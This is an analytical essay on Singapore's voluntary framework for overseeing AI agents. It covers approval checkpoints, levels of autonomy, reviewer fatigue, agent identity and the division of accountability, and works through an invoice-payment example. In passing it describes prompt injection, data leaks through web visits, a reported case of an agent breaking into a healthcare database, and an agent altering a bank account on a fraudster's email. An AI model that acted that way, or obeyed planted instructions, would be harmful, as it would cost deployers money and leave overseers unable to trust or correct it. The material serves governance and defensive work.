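# Human approval and accountability for AI agents: Singapore's framework in practice

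## What Singapore's framework asks of people who oversee AI agents

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. For example, an agent can find an unpaid bill, check it and pay it, whereas a chatbot can only explain it. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a guide for organisations that want to use agents. The framework, now in version 1.5, starts from the principle that people remain accountable for what their agents do. Much of its advice concerns one practical way to maintain that accountability, which is to have the agent stop before a sensitive action so that a person can decide whether it goes ahead.

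### Action-space and autonomy

An AI agent might, for example, process and pay supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the matching purchase order, compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the supplier file, records the invoice in the ledger and instructs the bank to pay.

IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent, but most agents have similar parts. A language model does the reasoning. Written instructions set its role, a memory can hold information from earlier work, and tools connect it to systems such as the ledger and the bank. In version 1.5, IMDA added controls and logging to the list of core components, and it counts human approval as a control. On that view, the approval step is part of the agent's design, and the organisation has to specify and test it like any other part.

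An agent's action-space and autonomy determine how much it can do. Its action-space is the set of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. An invoice agent that can only read the ledger cannot corrupt it, and one without a payment tool cannot send money to the wrong account. An agent with a web browser and a logged-in banking session has a far larger action-space, since it can do whatever a clerk could do at the same screen. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An invoice agent that must follow a fixed procedure and stop at any mismatch between invoice and purchase order has less autonomy than one told to settle disputed invoices using its own judgment.

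An agent's action-space and autonomy can vary separately. A company could let its agent pay any supplier in the world, but only by a fixed procedure and with approval at each step. It could also let the agent investigate a disputed invoice by any method, but with read access only. Human approval mostly limits autonomy. The agent still has the payment tool, so its action-space stays just as large if the reviewer (the person who approves, rejects or changes the proposed action) is careless. Removing the tool reduces the action-space without relying on anyone's attention.

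The agent could cause any of the five kinds of harm that IMDA lists. It might pay the wrong amount, pay an invoice that company policy required it to pass to a manager, treat some suppliers unfairly, leak their bank details, or swamp the accounting system with requests. An early mistake can also carry through later steps, so that a misread total ends up in the ledger and then in the payment. Invoices also come from outsiders, and IMDA warns that exposure to untrusted data opens agents to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

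### Origin and status

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched version 1.0 of the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), described it as the first of its kind in the world. According to a legal commentary, Mondaq's *Singapore Slings Agentic AI With A Model Governance Framework*, it builds on Singapore's 2019 general AI framework, which the government updated in 2020, and its 2024 framework for generative AI. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* includes supportive comments from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Resaro, which provides assurance for AI systems. All three have a commercial interest in the adoption of agents, so their support is weak evidence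 that the advice works.

Version 1.5 followed on 20 May 2026, during the ATxSummit technology conference, and drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). IMDA updated the text again on 5 June. The new version has many more practical examples. Three of them, from the professional services firm PwC, the technology company Tencent and the recruitment software company X0PA, deal with human accountability. They describe how each company arranges human review but give no figures for how many errors the reviewers catch.

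Version 1.5 of the framework appears to be current as of early November 2026, although a revision may be coming. On 7 October, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems (The Business Times, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*; CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). MPs had raised the matter after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database. A week after Tan's statement, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, which builds on the framework launched in January (The Straits Times, *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*). None of this coverage mentions a newer version of the framework.

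The framework is voluntary. Mondaq notes that it creates no binding legal obligations, and IMDA phrases most of its advice as things that organisations "should consider". However, a law-firm note, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and Tan told Parliament that existing regulations apply to agents too. It is less clear how the law would divide liability for a bad payment, and IMDA has published a separate discussion paper on that question.

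IMDA wrote the framework for deployers, meaning organisations that use agents they have built or bought. On 6 November 2026, IMDA and two other agencies issued separate advice telling consumers to keep control of consequential actions. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, the agencies advised people to choose one-time approval over an "always-allow" option. The same principle applies to a company, but its employees approve actions on its behalf, so it has to decide which of them will do this and find out whether they do it well.

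### The four dimensions

IMDA sorts its advice into four dimensions:

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation decides whether an agent suits the task at all, and limits its tools, permissions and freedom of decision before it starts work.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The organisation settles who is responsible for what, and arranges human oversight that stays effective over time.
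- **Implement technical controls and processes.** Developers build limits into the system, test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards.
- **Enable end-user responsibility.** The organisation tells users what the agent can do and what data it can reach, and trains employees who work with it so that they can oversee it without losing their own skills.

IMDA intends organisations to work through these more than once. If monitoring finds something odd in the invoice agent's payments, the company should check whether it gave the agent too much access.

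The framework covers human approval mainly under its accountability dimension, where IMDA sees three difficulties. Agents decide on their actions while working, so nobody can assign responsibility for each action in advance, as they could in a fixed workflow. Several companies may have contributed to the agent, so each can easily blame another. And people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well so far. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament on 4 November, stating the underlying principle in a debate covered by AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

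Overseeing an agent starts with deciding who is responsible for what. IMDA suggests duties for senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, and advises deployers to use contracts to settle obligations with outside suppliers. For the invoice agent, the finance director might decide which payments it may make, the product team might be responsible for testing it, and an accounts clerk might review the payments it proposes.

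Next, the organisation defines the significant checkpoints at which the agent must wait for approval. IMDA's examples include payments, because they are hard to reverse. The approval request should be short and clear, and show the clerk the risk. A yes or no is enough for a straightforward action. For a complicated one, letting the clerk edit the agent's plan may be more useful. For a high-risk one, the organisation can require a written reason before accepting the decision.

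Reviewers need training in how agents fail, for instance by relying on a payment policy that the company has replaced. They also need to know the subject, because someone who has never reconciled a ledger will struggle to judge an agent's entries in one. The organisation should audit the approvals regularly to see whether the oversight still works.

IMDA recommends automated monitoring in addition to human review, because a person who looks at one request at a time can miss a pattern across many. Software could raise an alert when the invoice agent repeatedly tries to open a system it isn't authorized to use, or when its payments suddenly differ from last month's. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action by default when the approval process breaks down, for example when no reviewer can be reached.

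### Four levels of human involvement

How often the agent should have to stop is a separate choice. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, citing *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

At the level called "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action. The invoice agent needs approval before it looks up the purchase order, before it opens the supplier file, and before each later step through to the payment. In version 1.0 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the person directed and approved each step. Version 1.5 replaces directing with reviewing, which makes the role more passive despite the word "operates" in the name.

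Under "agent and human collaborate", the agent needs approval only at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. The invoice agent can read and compare documents freely, but it stops for approval before the ledger entry and again before the payment. At any time, the clerk can also pause the agent, or take over and correct an entry herself.

Under "agent operates, human approves", the agent needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails. The company might let the agent pay invoices of up to S$5,000 but have it ask for approval of larger sums and of any invoice it cannot match to an order. The agent would then pay most suppliers without any employee seeing the invoice.

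Finally, with "agent operates, human observes", the agent pays every invoice on its own, and an accountant may check a sample afterwards. The accountant can still find a mistaken payment, but the company will already have paid it and will have to get the money back.

A deployer can choose different levels for different tasks that the same agent does. Dayos, an enterprise software company among IMDA's case studies, gives its IT support agent more or less freedom depending on the type of request. The invoice agent could record entries under one level and make payments under another.

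### Why people cannot approve everything

In its executive summary, IMDA rules out having a person approve every action as a general answer, even though it looks safest, because continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". This happens quickly, even at modest volumes. As an invented example, suppose the company receives 400 invoices a day, the agent takes the five actions described above for each, a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request, and one payment in twenty is above the S$5,000 limit. Leaving failures aside, the daily load is as follows.

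| Level | What waits for approval | Requests a day | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | All five actions | 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Agent and human collaborate | Ledger entry and payment | 800 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Agent operates, human approves | Payments above S$5,000 | 20 | 10 minutes |
| Agent operates, human observes | Nothing | 0 | None before payment |

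Approving every request would take at least two people a full working day, most of it spent on routine steps such as opening a file. With only 20 requests, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours, but 380 payments a day would go out with no human check beforehand.

Even reviewers who have time to answer every request may not examine them. IMDA warns that continuous approval can lead to automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable so far. It can also lead to what IMDA calls alert fatigue or review fatigue. A better name here is approval fatigue, since it is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests.

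Automation bias and approval fatigue are easy to confuse because both lead to rubber-stamping, which means approving requests without examining them. Suppose the invoice agent has made 3,000 correct payments and now proposes one to a bank account the supplier has never used. Because of automation bias, even a well-rested reviewer may notice the new account and approve the payment anyway, assuming the agent must have checked it. This bias tends to grow with the agent's record of success. Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests, and a tired reviewer on the six-hundredth of the day may not notice the account at all, even if he has never much trusted the agent. Cutting the number of requests should help the tired reviewer, but there is no obvious reason it would make the trusting one more suspicious. IMDA expects automation bias to become a bigger concern as agents become more capable.

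In January, IMDA asked for regular audits of human oversight. Version 1.5 added metrics such as the override rate and response time. The override rate is the share of proposed actions that reviewers reject or change, and a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Very quick responses may point to automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, and notes that an agent designed to seem human may influence the people who check it.

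## Assigning responsibility for an agent's actions

A company must settle which decisions are the reviewer's before it can judge how well the reviewer does the job. IMDA's example divides duties among four groups, and each organisation can adapt it.

### Duties inside the organisation

| Group | Duties that IMDA suggests | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision-makers, such as directors and department heads | Set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalating problems | The finance director decides which payments the agent may make without approval |
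| Product teams | Design, test, release and monitor the agent, and teach users to use it responsibly | The team decides what the clerk sees when the agent asks for approval |
| Cybersecurity teams | Define baseline safeguards, model threats and attack the system themselves to find weaknesses | The team tries to fool the agent with a forged invoice |
| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow policy and report faults | The clerk reports that the agent keeps misreading one supplier's totals |

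None of these groups has the explicit duty of approving what the agent does. IMDA describes users as people who use the agent's output in their work, and gives them the same duties any careful employee would have with new software. It covers approvals separately, under human oversight, and does not say which group the reviewer belongs to. A company that copied the four groups into its policy could end up with a reviewer who has no written duties or authority.

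PwC Singapore's arrangement, one of the case studies in the framework, handles this better. Its in-house development team, the AI Factory, built an application in which three agents draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. An employee chooses the sections, and the agents find the source material and produce a draft in seconds. PwC divides the work of overseeing them as follows:

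- The use case owner confirms that the application meets a legitimate business need. The owner remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that suitable human oversight is in place.
- The Technology Risk Management Team helps to assess the security and compliance risks, and advises on controls such as access rights.
- The AI Factory designs and maintains the application. It also watches for changes in the underlying models and manages the updates, so that users don't have to.
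- The end users, who are specialists in the subject, check each draft for accuracy, completeness and method before anyone relies on it.

PwC separates the person who reviews the output from the use case owner, who is accountable for the quality of the review. If a specialist had only an hour to check ten reports, they could raise the problem with the use case owner, who would have to fix it. For the invoice agent, the natural owner is the finance director.

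However, this case is easy because a specialist can correct a bad paragraph any time before someone relies on it, while a company may never recover a mistaken payment. PwC's account also doesn't describe a reviewer missing an error, so it is unclear how the firm would divide the blame if that happened.

### Suppliers and contracts

Other organisations probably built most of what the company's agent runs on. In IMDA's simplified value chain, a model developer trains the language model and a platform provider offers the environment for building and running agents. A system provider sells the invoice application, and tooling providers supply the connections to the ledger and the bank. The company is the deployer and the clerk is an end user. One organisation can have several of these roles, so a company that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer.

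The deployer remains accountable whatever its suppliers do. IMDA advises deployers to check that their contracts clearly state each party's obligations, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk of using the agent.

A contract may make a supplier pay for a failure, but the company still has to explain the failure to whoever lost money, and the supplier may hold the information it needs to do so. IMDA warns that outside agents can be hard to observe. A customer may not know what information the agent relies on, what it infers from conversations or where it stores data. The company should ask for disclosures about the agent's capabilities, separate identity credentials for each agent, and logs of the tools the agent used and the data it opened. If a vendor can't provide these,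 the company can choose another vendor, build its own system or limit how it uses the agent, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it. Only the last option may be realistic for a small company, since it has little bargaining power over a large software vendor and may lack the staff to build its own system.

The pharmaceutical company MSD limits the problem by confining each vendor's agents to that vendor's own software by default. For example, an agent that comes with an accounting product can work inside that product but cannot access MSD's other systems.

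Responsibility is even harder to assign when suppliers use their own agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe three settings in which agents interact: within one organisation, between organisations that have agreed on rules, and on the open internet with no common authority. They argue that the deployer has fewer of the available controls in each successive setting. An invoice agent that reads email from anyone is close to the third. The company can govern how its own agent responds to an invoice, but it cannot inspect or correct the supplier's agent that wrote it.

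### Whose authority the agent uses

If the invoice agent logs in to the bank with the clerk's password, the bank's records will show that the clerk made every payment, including the ones she never saw. To avoid this, IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and that the company link this identity to someone accountable for the agent. Records should show whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular person. A central system should issue and track the identities, so that the company knows which agents it has and can remove those it no longer needs.

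A weakness of this advice is that it allows the company to link an agent to a department or a supervising agent instead of a human user. Each member of a department can say that another was responsible, and a supervising agent is software that itself needs someone to answer for it. The Government Technology Agency, which builds digital services for Singapore's public sector, is developing an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. A company could keep a similar list that names a responsible person for every agent.

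The agent also needs permission to act. IMDA advises that permissions be narrow, that they expire after a set time or session, and that the agent be unable to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the clerk can approve payments of up to S$20,000, she should not be able to authorise the agent to pay S$50,000, because she could then use it to get round her own limit. For the same reason, if the agent asks for approval to pay S$50,000, the request should go to someone who could have made that payment without the agent.

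The rule is harder to apply when the agent's permissions come from its role, which IMDA also allows. An invoice agent might be able to pay up to S$100,000 whoever is using it, so a junior clerk could trigger a payment far above her own limit. Whoever set up the role then answers for the agent's authority, and the company needs a record of who that was. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle such cases poorly because they assume fixed permissions and a single person behind each account. They are poorly suited to an agent that serves several employees with different permissions, or one that creates other agents to do part of its work.

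Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, gives its payroll agent narrow authority that must be renewed each month. Before each month's run, the human resources director issues a digital credential listing the employee records the agent may use, the government contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Each run can therefore be traced to a named director who decided in advance what the agent could do. The limit on the total would not, on its own, stop a payment of the right size to the wrong account. Terminal 3 sells this kind of privacy infrastructure, and its description of the system includes no error rates.

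Jasmin Lau told Parliament on 4 November that confidence in agents depends on knowing who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates banks, is working with financial institutions and AI firms on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, AsiaOne reports. In October, four technology companies demonstrated a method developed with IMDA for verifying agents' identities across independent platforms, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*. The government is still considering whether the country needs a national registry. Systems like these can establish which agent acted and whether it had permission, but not whether the person listed as accountable had any real control over what it did.

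### When accountability is meaningful

IMDA wants people to be "meaningfully accountable" and recommends practices to support this, such as checkpoints and audits, but it provides no test of whether a particular reviewer meets that standard. When the MP Sylvia Lim asked in May how the government would ensure meaningful accountability for agents that deal with the public, MDDI (2026) also answered with practices, saying that organisations should require human review for high-stakes or irreversible actions and tell people when they are dealing with an agent.

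Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues propose something closer to a test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which combines work from philosophy, law, psychology and computer science. They argue that people oversee a system effectively only if they have sufficient causal power over it and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They hold that the first three conditions also determine whether someone is morally responsible for the outcome.

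Suppose a clerk has ten minutes a day to answer twenty payment requests, and her manager reverses most of her rejections because suppliers complain about late payment. She has little causal power, since most of the payments she rejects go out anyway. She also lacks access to the facts, because half a minute is too short to open the supplier file and compare account numbers. Fatigue and pressure from her manager can weaken her self-control, meaning her ability to act on her own judgment. She may start with the right intentions, but if the company also rewards her for an empty queue, she may gradually come to focus on clearing requests instead of checking them.

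This clerk is not responsible for a bad payment in Sterz and colleagues' sense, even if her job description says she is. Some experiments suggest that people check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions, but expecting to answer for a payment does not give her more time or stop her manager from overruling her. The company has to make those changes, for example by cutting the number of requests or assigning more hours to them, and by allowing only the finance director to reverse a rejection, with a written reason.

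The four conditions don't include thresholds, so a company will have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch to know whether two minutes per request is enough. The conditions are still easy to check before launch, because a company doesn't need an experiment to find out that a reviewer's rejections have no effect.

### Blame and false reassurance

Naming a reviewer can make matters worse if that person is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this often happens to the people closest to a complex automated system. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A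 valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because of a control room light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the initial blame fell on them.

The clerk is in a similar position if she has no practical way to check the statement in the agent's request that an invoice "matches". Some of the framework's advice could increase the danger. Requiring a written reason for every high-risk approval creates a document with the clerk's name on it, and looking for reviewers whose decisions seem unusual focuses an audit on individuals. Both are sensible ways to find out whether oversight works, but a company could also use them to find someone to blame.

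The best approach is to assign accountability according to power. IMDA holds the organisation accountable as well as the people who oversee the agent, and PwC's use case owner is accountable for the conditions in which reviewers work. A company could go further and agree not to discipline a reviewer for a missed error unless the use case owner can show that the reviewer had the time, information and authority to catch it. This rule would make it harder to blame the reviewer than to examine the system, though some temptation to blame the reviewer would remain.

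Ben Green's objection would apply even if nobody blamed the reviewer unfairly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can point to the official who has the final say to justify adopting an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, and the public gets a false sense of security.

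Green's evidence concerns algorithms that inform decisions about people, such as predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. An official cannot look up whether such a prediction is true, but a clerk approving an agent's payment can look up whether the bank account belongs to the supplier. There is therefore more reason to hope that the clerk will catch errors, if she has the means to check. This weakens the first part of Green's argument for some agents but does little to weaken the second, since a finance director might still accept an unreliable agent because a clerk approves its payments.

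Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could then review that case. A private company has no equivalent of the public review, but its board or a regulator could demand the same evidence. IMDA comes close to this in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It tells deployers to verify before launch that human approval works as intended, for example by attempting forbidden actions and seeing whether the system stops them. This tests the software, but the company would also need to test whether the reviewer rejects bad requests.

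### What the law requires

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires a company that develops a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which covers part of what the overruled clerk lacked. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

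These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already subject to EU safety rules, such as toys. X0PA's recruitment agents would probably come under the first date if a company used them in the EU. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not cover the invoice agent. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it.

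Singapore has no equivalent duty, and the government has so far avoided committing to one. Lim also asked in May what would trigger a change from a voluntary framework to enforceable standards, and the answer did not include a trigger. In July another MP, Alex Yeo, asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI (2026) replied that existing laws cover many AI risks and that the need for regulation depends on the use, the harm and how well current measures work. When asked in August what standard of care applies to deployers, MDDI (2026) referred to the framework and its July reply.

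In a written reply on 6 October, Josephine Teo went somewhat further, saying that the government was studying whether high-risk uses need new safeguards, as reported in CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. These could include more rigorous testing, tighter controls on deployment, stronger regulatory oversight and independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work. The last resembles Green's proposal. If the government applied it to human approval, a deployer would have to show that its reviewers catch errors.

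The next day, Tan Kiat How said the organisations that use and run the systems were mainly responsible for safeguards. "The onus is on Singapore and our organisations," he said, especially those that run critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*. He was less firm about the companies that develop the most advanced models, saying the government would "welcome" it if they took responsibility for harm and rectified it quickly, CNA reported. Teo also declined to require those developers to give the government access to their models, arguing that a rigid rule might make them less cooperative. The government therefore expects more of deployers than of developers, although developers know most about how the models behave.

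Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong discussed payments in a speech at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 18 November. He said that agents must work within defined authority and limits, and that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for actions taken on their behalf (The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime*). Under that principle, a company would be accountable if its invoice agent paid the wrong account.

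### Tracing a wrong payment

Suppose the company has also let its invoice agent update the supplier file. On Monday a fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails details of a new bank account, and the agent changes the file. On Friday the fraudster sends an invoice for S$18,000 with a genuine order number and the new account. The agent finds that the invoice, order and file all agree. Because the sum is above S$5,000, it asks the clerk for approval. The request shows the supplier's name, the amount and a note that all details match. She approves it in the half minute the company allows. Three weeks later the real supplier asks for payment.

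Although the fraudster caused the loss, the company must explain the delay to the supplier, whom it will usually still have to pay, and ask the bank to try to recover the money. Duties within the company and at its vendor might be divided as follows.

| Party | What they must explain | What they must repair | How they could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director, as owner | Why the agent could change bank details | The agent's permissions and the clerk's working conditions | By requiring a person to confirm every change of account |
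| Product team | What the agent did, using its logs | The approval request | By showing the clerk that the account was new |
| Cybersecurity team | Why its tests missed a common fraud | The tests | By sending the agent a forged change of account before launch |
| Clerk | What she saw and why she approved | Nothing | By phoning the supplier, had she known of the change |
| Software vendor | Any part of the agent's behaviour that only it can see | Whatever the contract guarantees | By blocking changes to bank details by default |

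The decisive error happened on Monday, four days before anyone asked the clerk for anything. If the company keeps proper identity records, they will show that the agent changed the account independently. The finance director had given it permission to do so and is accountable for that.

Although the clerk is the obvious person to blame, as the only one who approved the payment, the request contained nothing to make her suspicious and she had no time to look further. She would share responsibility for approving it if the request had said that an email had changed the account on Monday, and if she had been free to hold the payment and phone the supplier. Even then, the finance director would have to explain why an email was enough to change a supplier's bank account.

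## Choosing which actions need human approval

In the fraud example, the company had an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's decision, on the payment but not on the change of bank account. To avoid such gaps, the finance director has to go through everything the agent can do and decide which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden.

### The four classes of action

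IMDA recommends human approval for four classes of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields like healthcare or law, and anything that may create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments
- atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
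- actions that users have chosen themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The classes overlap. Changing a supplier's bank account is high-stakes because it edits sensitive data, and it is also atypical if the supplier has used the same account for ten years.

The finance director can list most high-stakes and irreversible actions before launch by going through the agent's tools. Atypical behaviour is harder to list because software has to detect it while the agent is working. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, checks for atypical commands. If a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can request approval again. For the invoice agent, triggers might include a first payment to a new account or a bill three times the supplier's usual amount, though these will work poorly for suppliers with little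 payment history.

IMDA presents user-defined approvals as an addition to the organisation's own. The head of marketing, for example, could ask to see every invoice above S$1,000 charged to her budget. CodeBuddy also lets users loosen the defaults for low-risk projects, such as an internal documentation site. A company that allows this should decide which approvals users cannot switch off.

For further examples, IMDA refers readers to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which also counts payments, deletions and communications as irreversible. That report is mainly about automated monitoring. Besides stakes and reversibility, it considers what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than one with a fixed workflow, so a company might require it to get human approval for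 an action that the fixed-workflow agent may take alone.

### The risk factors behind the classes

The classes reflect the factors IMDA uses to judge whether a task suits an agent. Some of these factors affect how much harm a mistake would do: how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and how easily someone could reverse its actions. A wrong payment does more harm than a poor summary of an internal meeting, and rescheduling a meeting is easier than taking back an email to a customer.

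Other factors affect how likely a mistake is. They include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the whole system, and how little a vendor reveals about its agent. Access to outside systems affects both the likelihood of a mistake and the harm it could cause, because it can let data leak out and hidden instructions come in.

IMDA applies these factors to a use case as a whole, but a company can also apply them to each action. Reading a purchase order scores low on nearly all of them. Changing a supplier's bank details scores high on most, since the data is sensitive, the request often comes from outside, and nobody may notice a mistake until the money has been sent.

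Read-only actions are not always safe. An agent that has just read the supplier file could leak it by opening a web address that contains the data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replayed recorded agent runs under different approval rules. In 29 successful attacks traced to a particular action, a rule based on whether the agent was reading or writing would have stopped 18 for approval. A rule that also treated web visits as possible leaks would have stopped all 29, with nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The attacks were a selected subset and all the runs came from one older model, so the figures may not carry over to other agents.

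### Three tiers at Dayos

Dayos used similar factors to sort its own IT support requests. It replaced ServiceNow, a commercial system for handling them, with an agent built on Hero, the platform Dayos sells. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

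| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the user confirms, and close the ticket. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts in the ledger, corrections to how systems exchange data, failed connections | Check logs, diagnose the problem and propose a fix. A qualified engineer must approve it before anything runs |
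| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. People handle these tickets |

Engineers therefore approve the agent's work on fewer than a third of tickets. The third question is a useful addition to IMDA's factors, because an approval step does little good if nobody can realistically review the action.

Some of the sorting is debatable. In tier 1, only the user who requested an action confirms it, and an employee who has asked for folder access has no reason to refuse it. Granting access also usually means changing someone's permissions, which Dayos puts in tier 3. Neither IMDA nor Dayos's press release about the case (2026) explains the difference. Even a password reset is only partly reversible. The company can set a new password, but an impostor who got the first one from the agent may have copied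 files long before the next audit.

Dayos says it retired the old system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It doesn't say how often the agent was wrong in any tier, so the case shows how a company can sort actions but doesn't show whether Dayos sorted them well.

The three tiers correspond roughly to allowing an action, asking a person and forbidding it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) turns these outcomes into a sequence of checks. The system first blocks whatever is on the forbidden list, then allows whatever is on the allowed list, and sends everything else to a person. A reviewer would therefore receive any kind of action that nobody had thought of. IMDA's advice to refuse by default would block such actions instead, which is safer for the invoice agent. A clerk may not know how to judge an action that the finance director never considered,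 and refusing it usually only causes a delay.

### Drafting without deciding at OCBC

The Singapore bank OCBC took a different approach and did not let its agents make decisions. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, has to establish where a client's money came from. The agents read tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, and draft a memo on the source of wealth. According to IMDA, each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking the draft, and works only when a predefined workflow triggers it. None of them decides whether to accept a client or lend money. People check the work at critical points, including after the agents assess the financial documents, and approve the final memo.

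This arrangement needs less sorting of actions, because a draft has no effect until someone relies on it. But a draft can still mislead the person who decides. Bank of Singapore (2025) reports that the tool cut the time for writing a report from ten days to one hour. Managers used to go through hundreds of pages for each report. A manager who finishes in an hour has probably read much less of the evidence, and may not notice that the draft leaves out one of the client's companies. Internal review teams assess the report afterwards and could still catch the omission.

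The bank has since given its agents a larger role. According to OCBC (2026), its newer HELIOS platform suggests people to approach and completes much of the background check before a manager first contacts a prospective client. Managers and review teams keep "ultimate accountability on review, judgment and decision making". It is unclear whether anyone checks which people the software leaves out.

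The invoice agent could work the same way, preparing every payment for a clerk to send, but this would require 400 human decisions a day. A private bank can justify a human decision on each new client because each client is worth a lot to it, but most invoices are not worth that much attention.

### When review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help the company decide which payments to review. It should require approval when

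**p × d × L > c**

where:

- *p* is the probability that the action is wrong
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, including delay and wrong rejections.

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. A review saves money only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices, so the loss is multiplied by both probabilities. Dividing both sides by *p* × *d* gives the smallest loss that justifies a review, which is *c* / (*p* × *d*).

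Suppose a review costs S$2. Of this, S$1 pays for two minutes of the clerk's time and S$0.50 covers the delay. The other S$0.50 covers wrong rejections, if the clerk rejects one correct payment in a hundred and each mistake costs S$50 to fix. If 1% of payments are wrong and the clerk catches 60% of those, the threshold is 2 / (0.01 × 0.6), or about S$333. If the clerk catches only 10%, the threshold rises to S$2,000.

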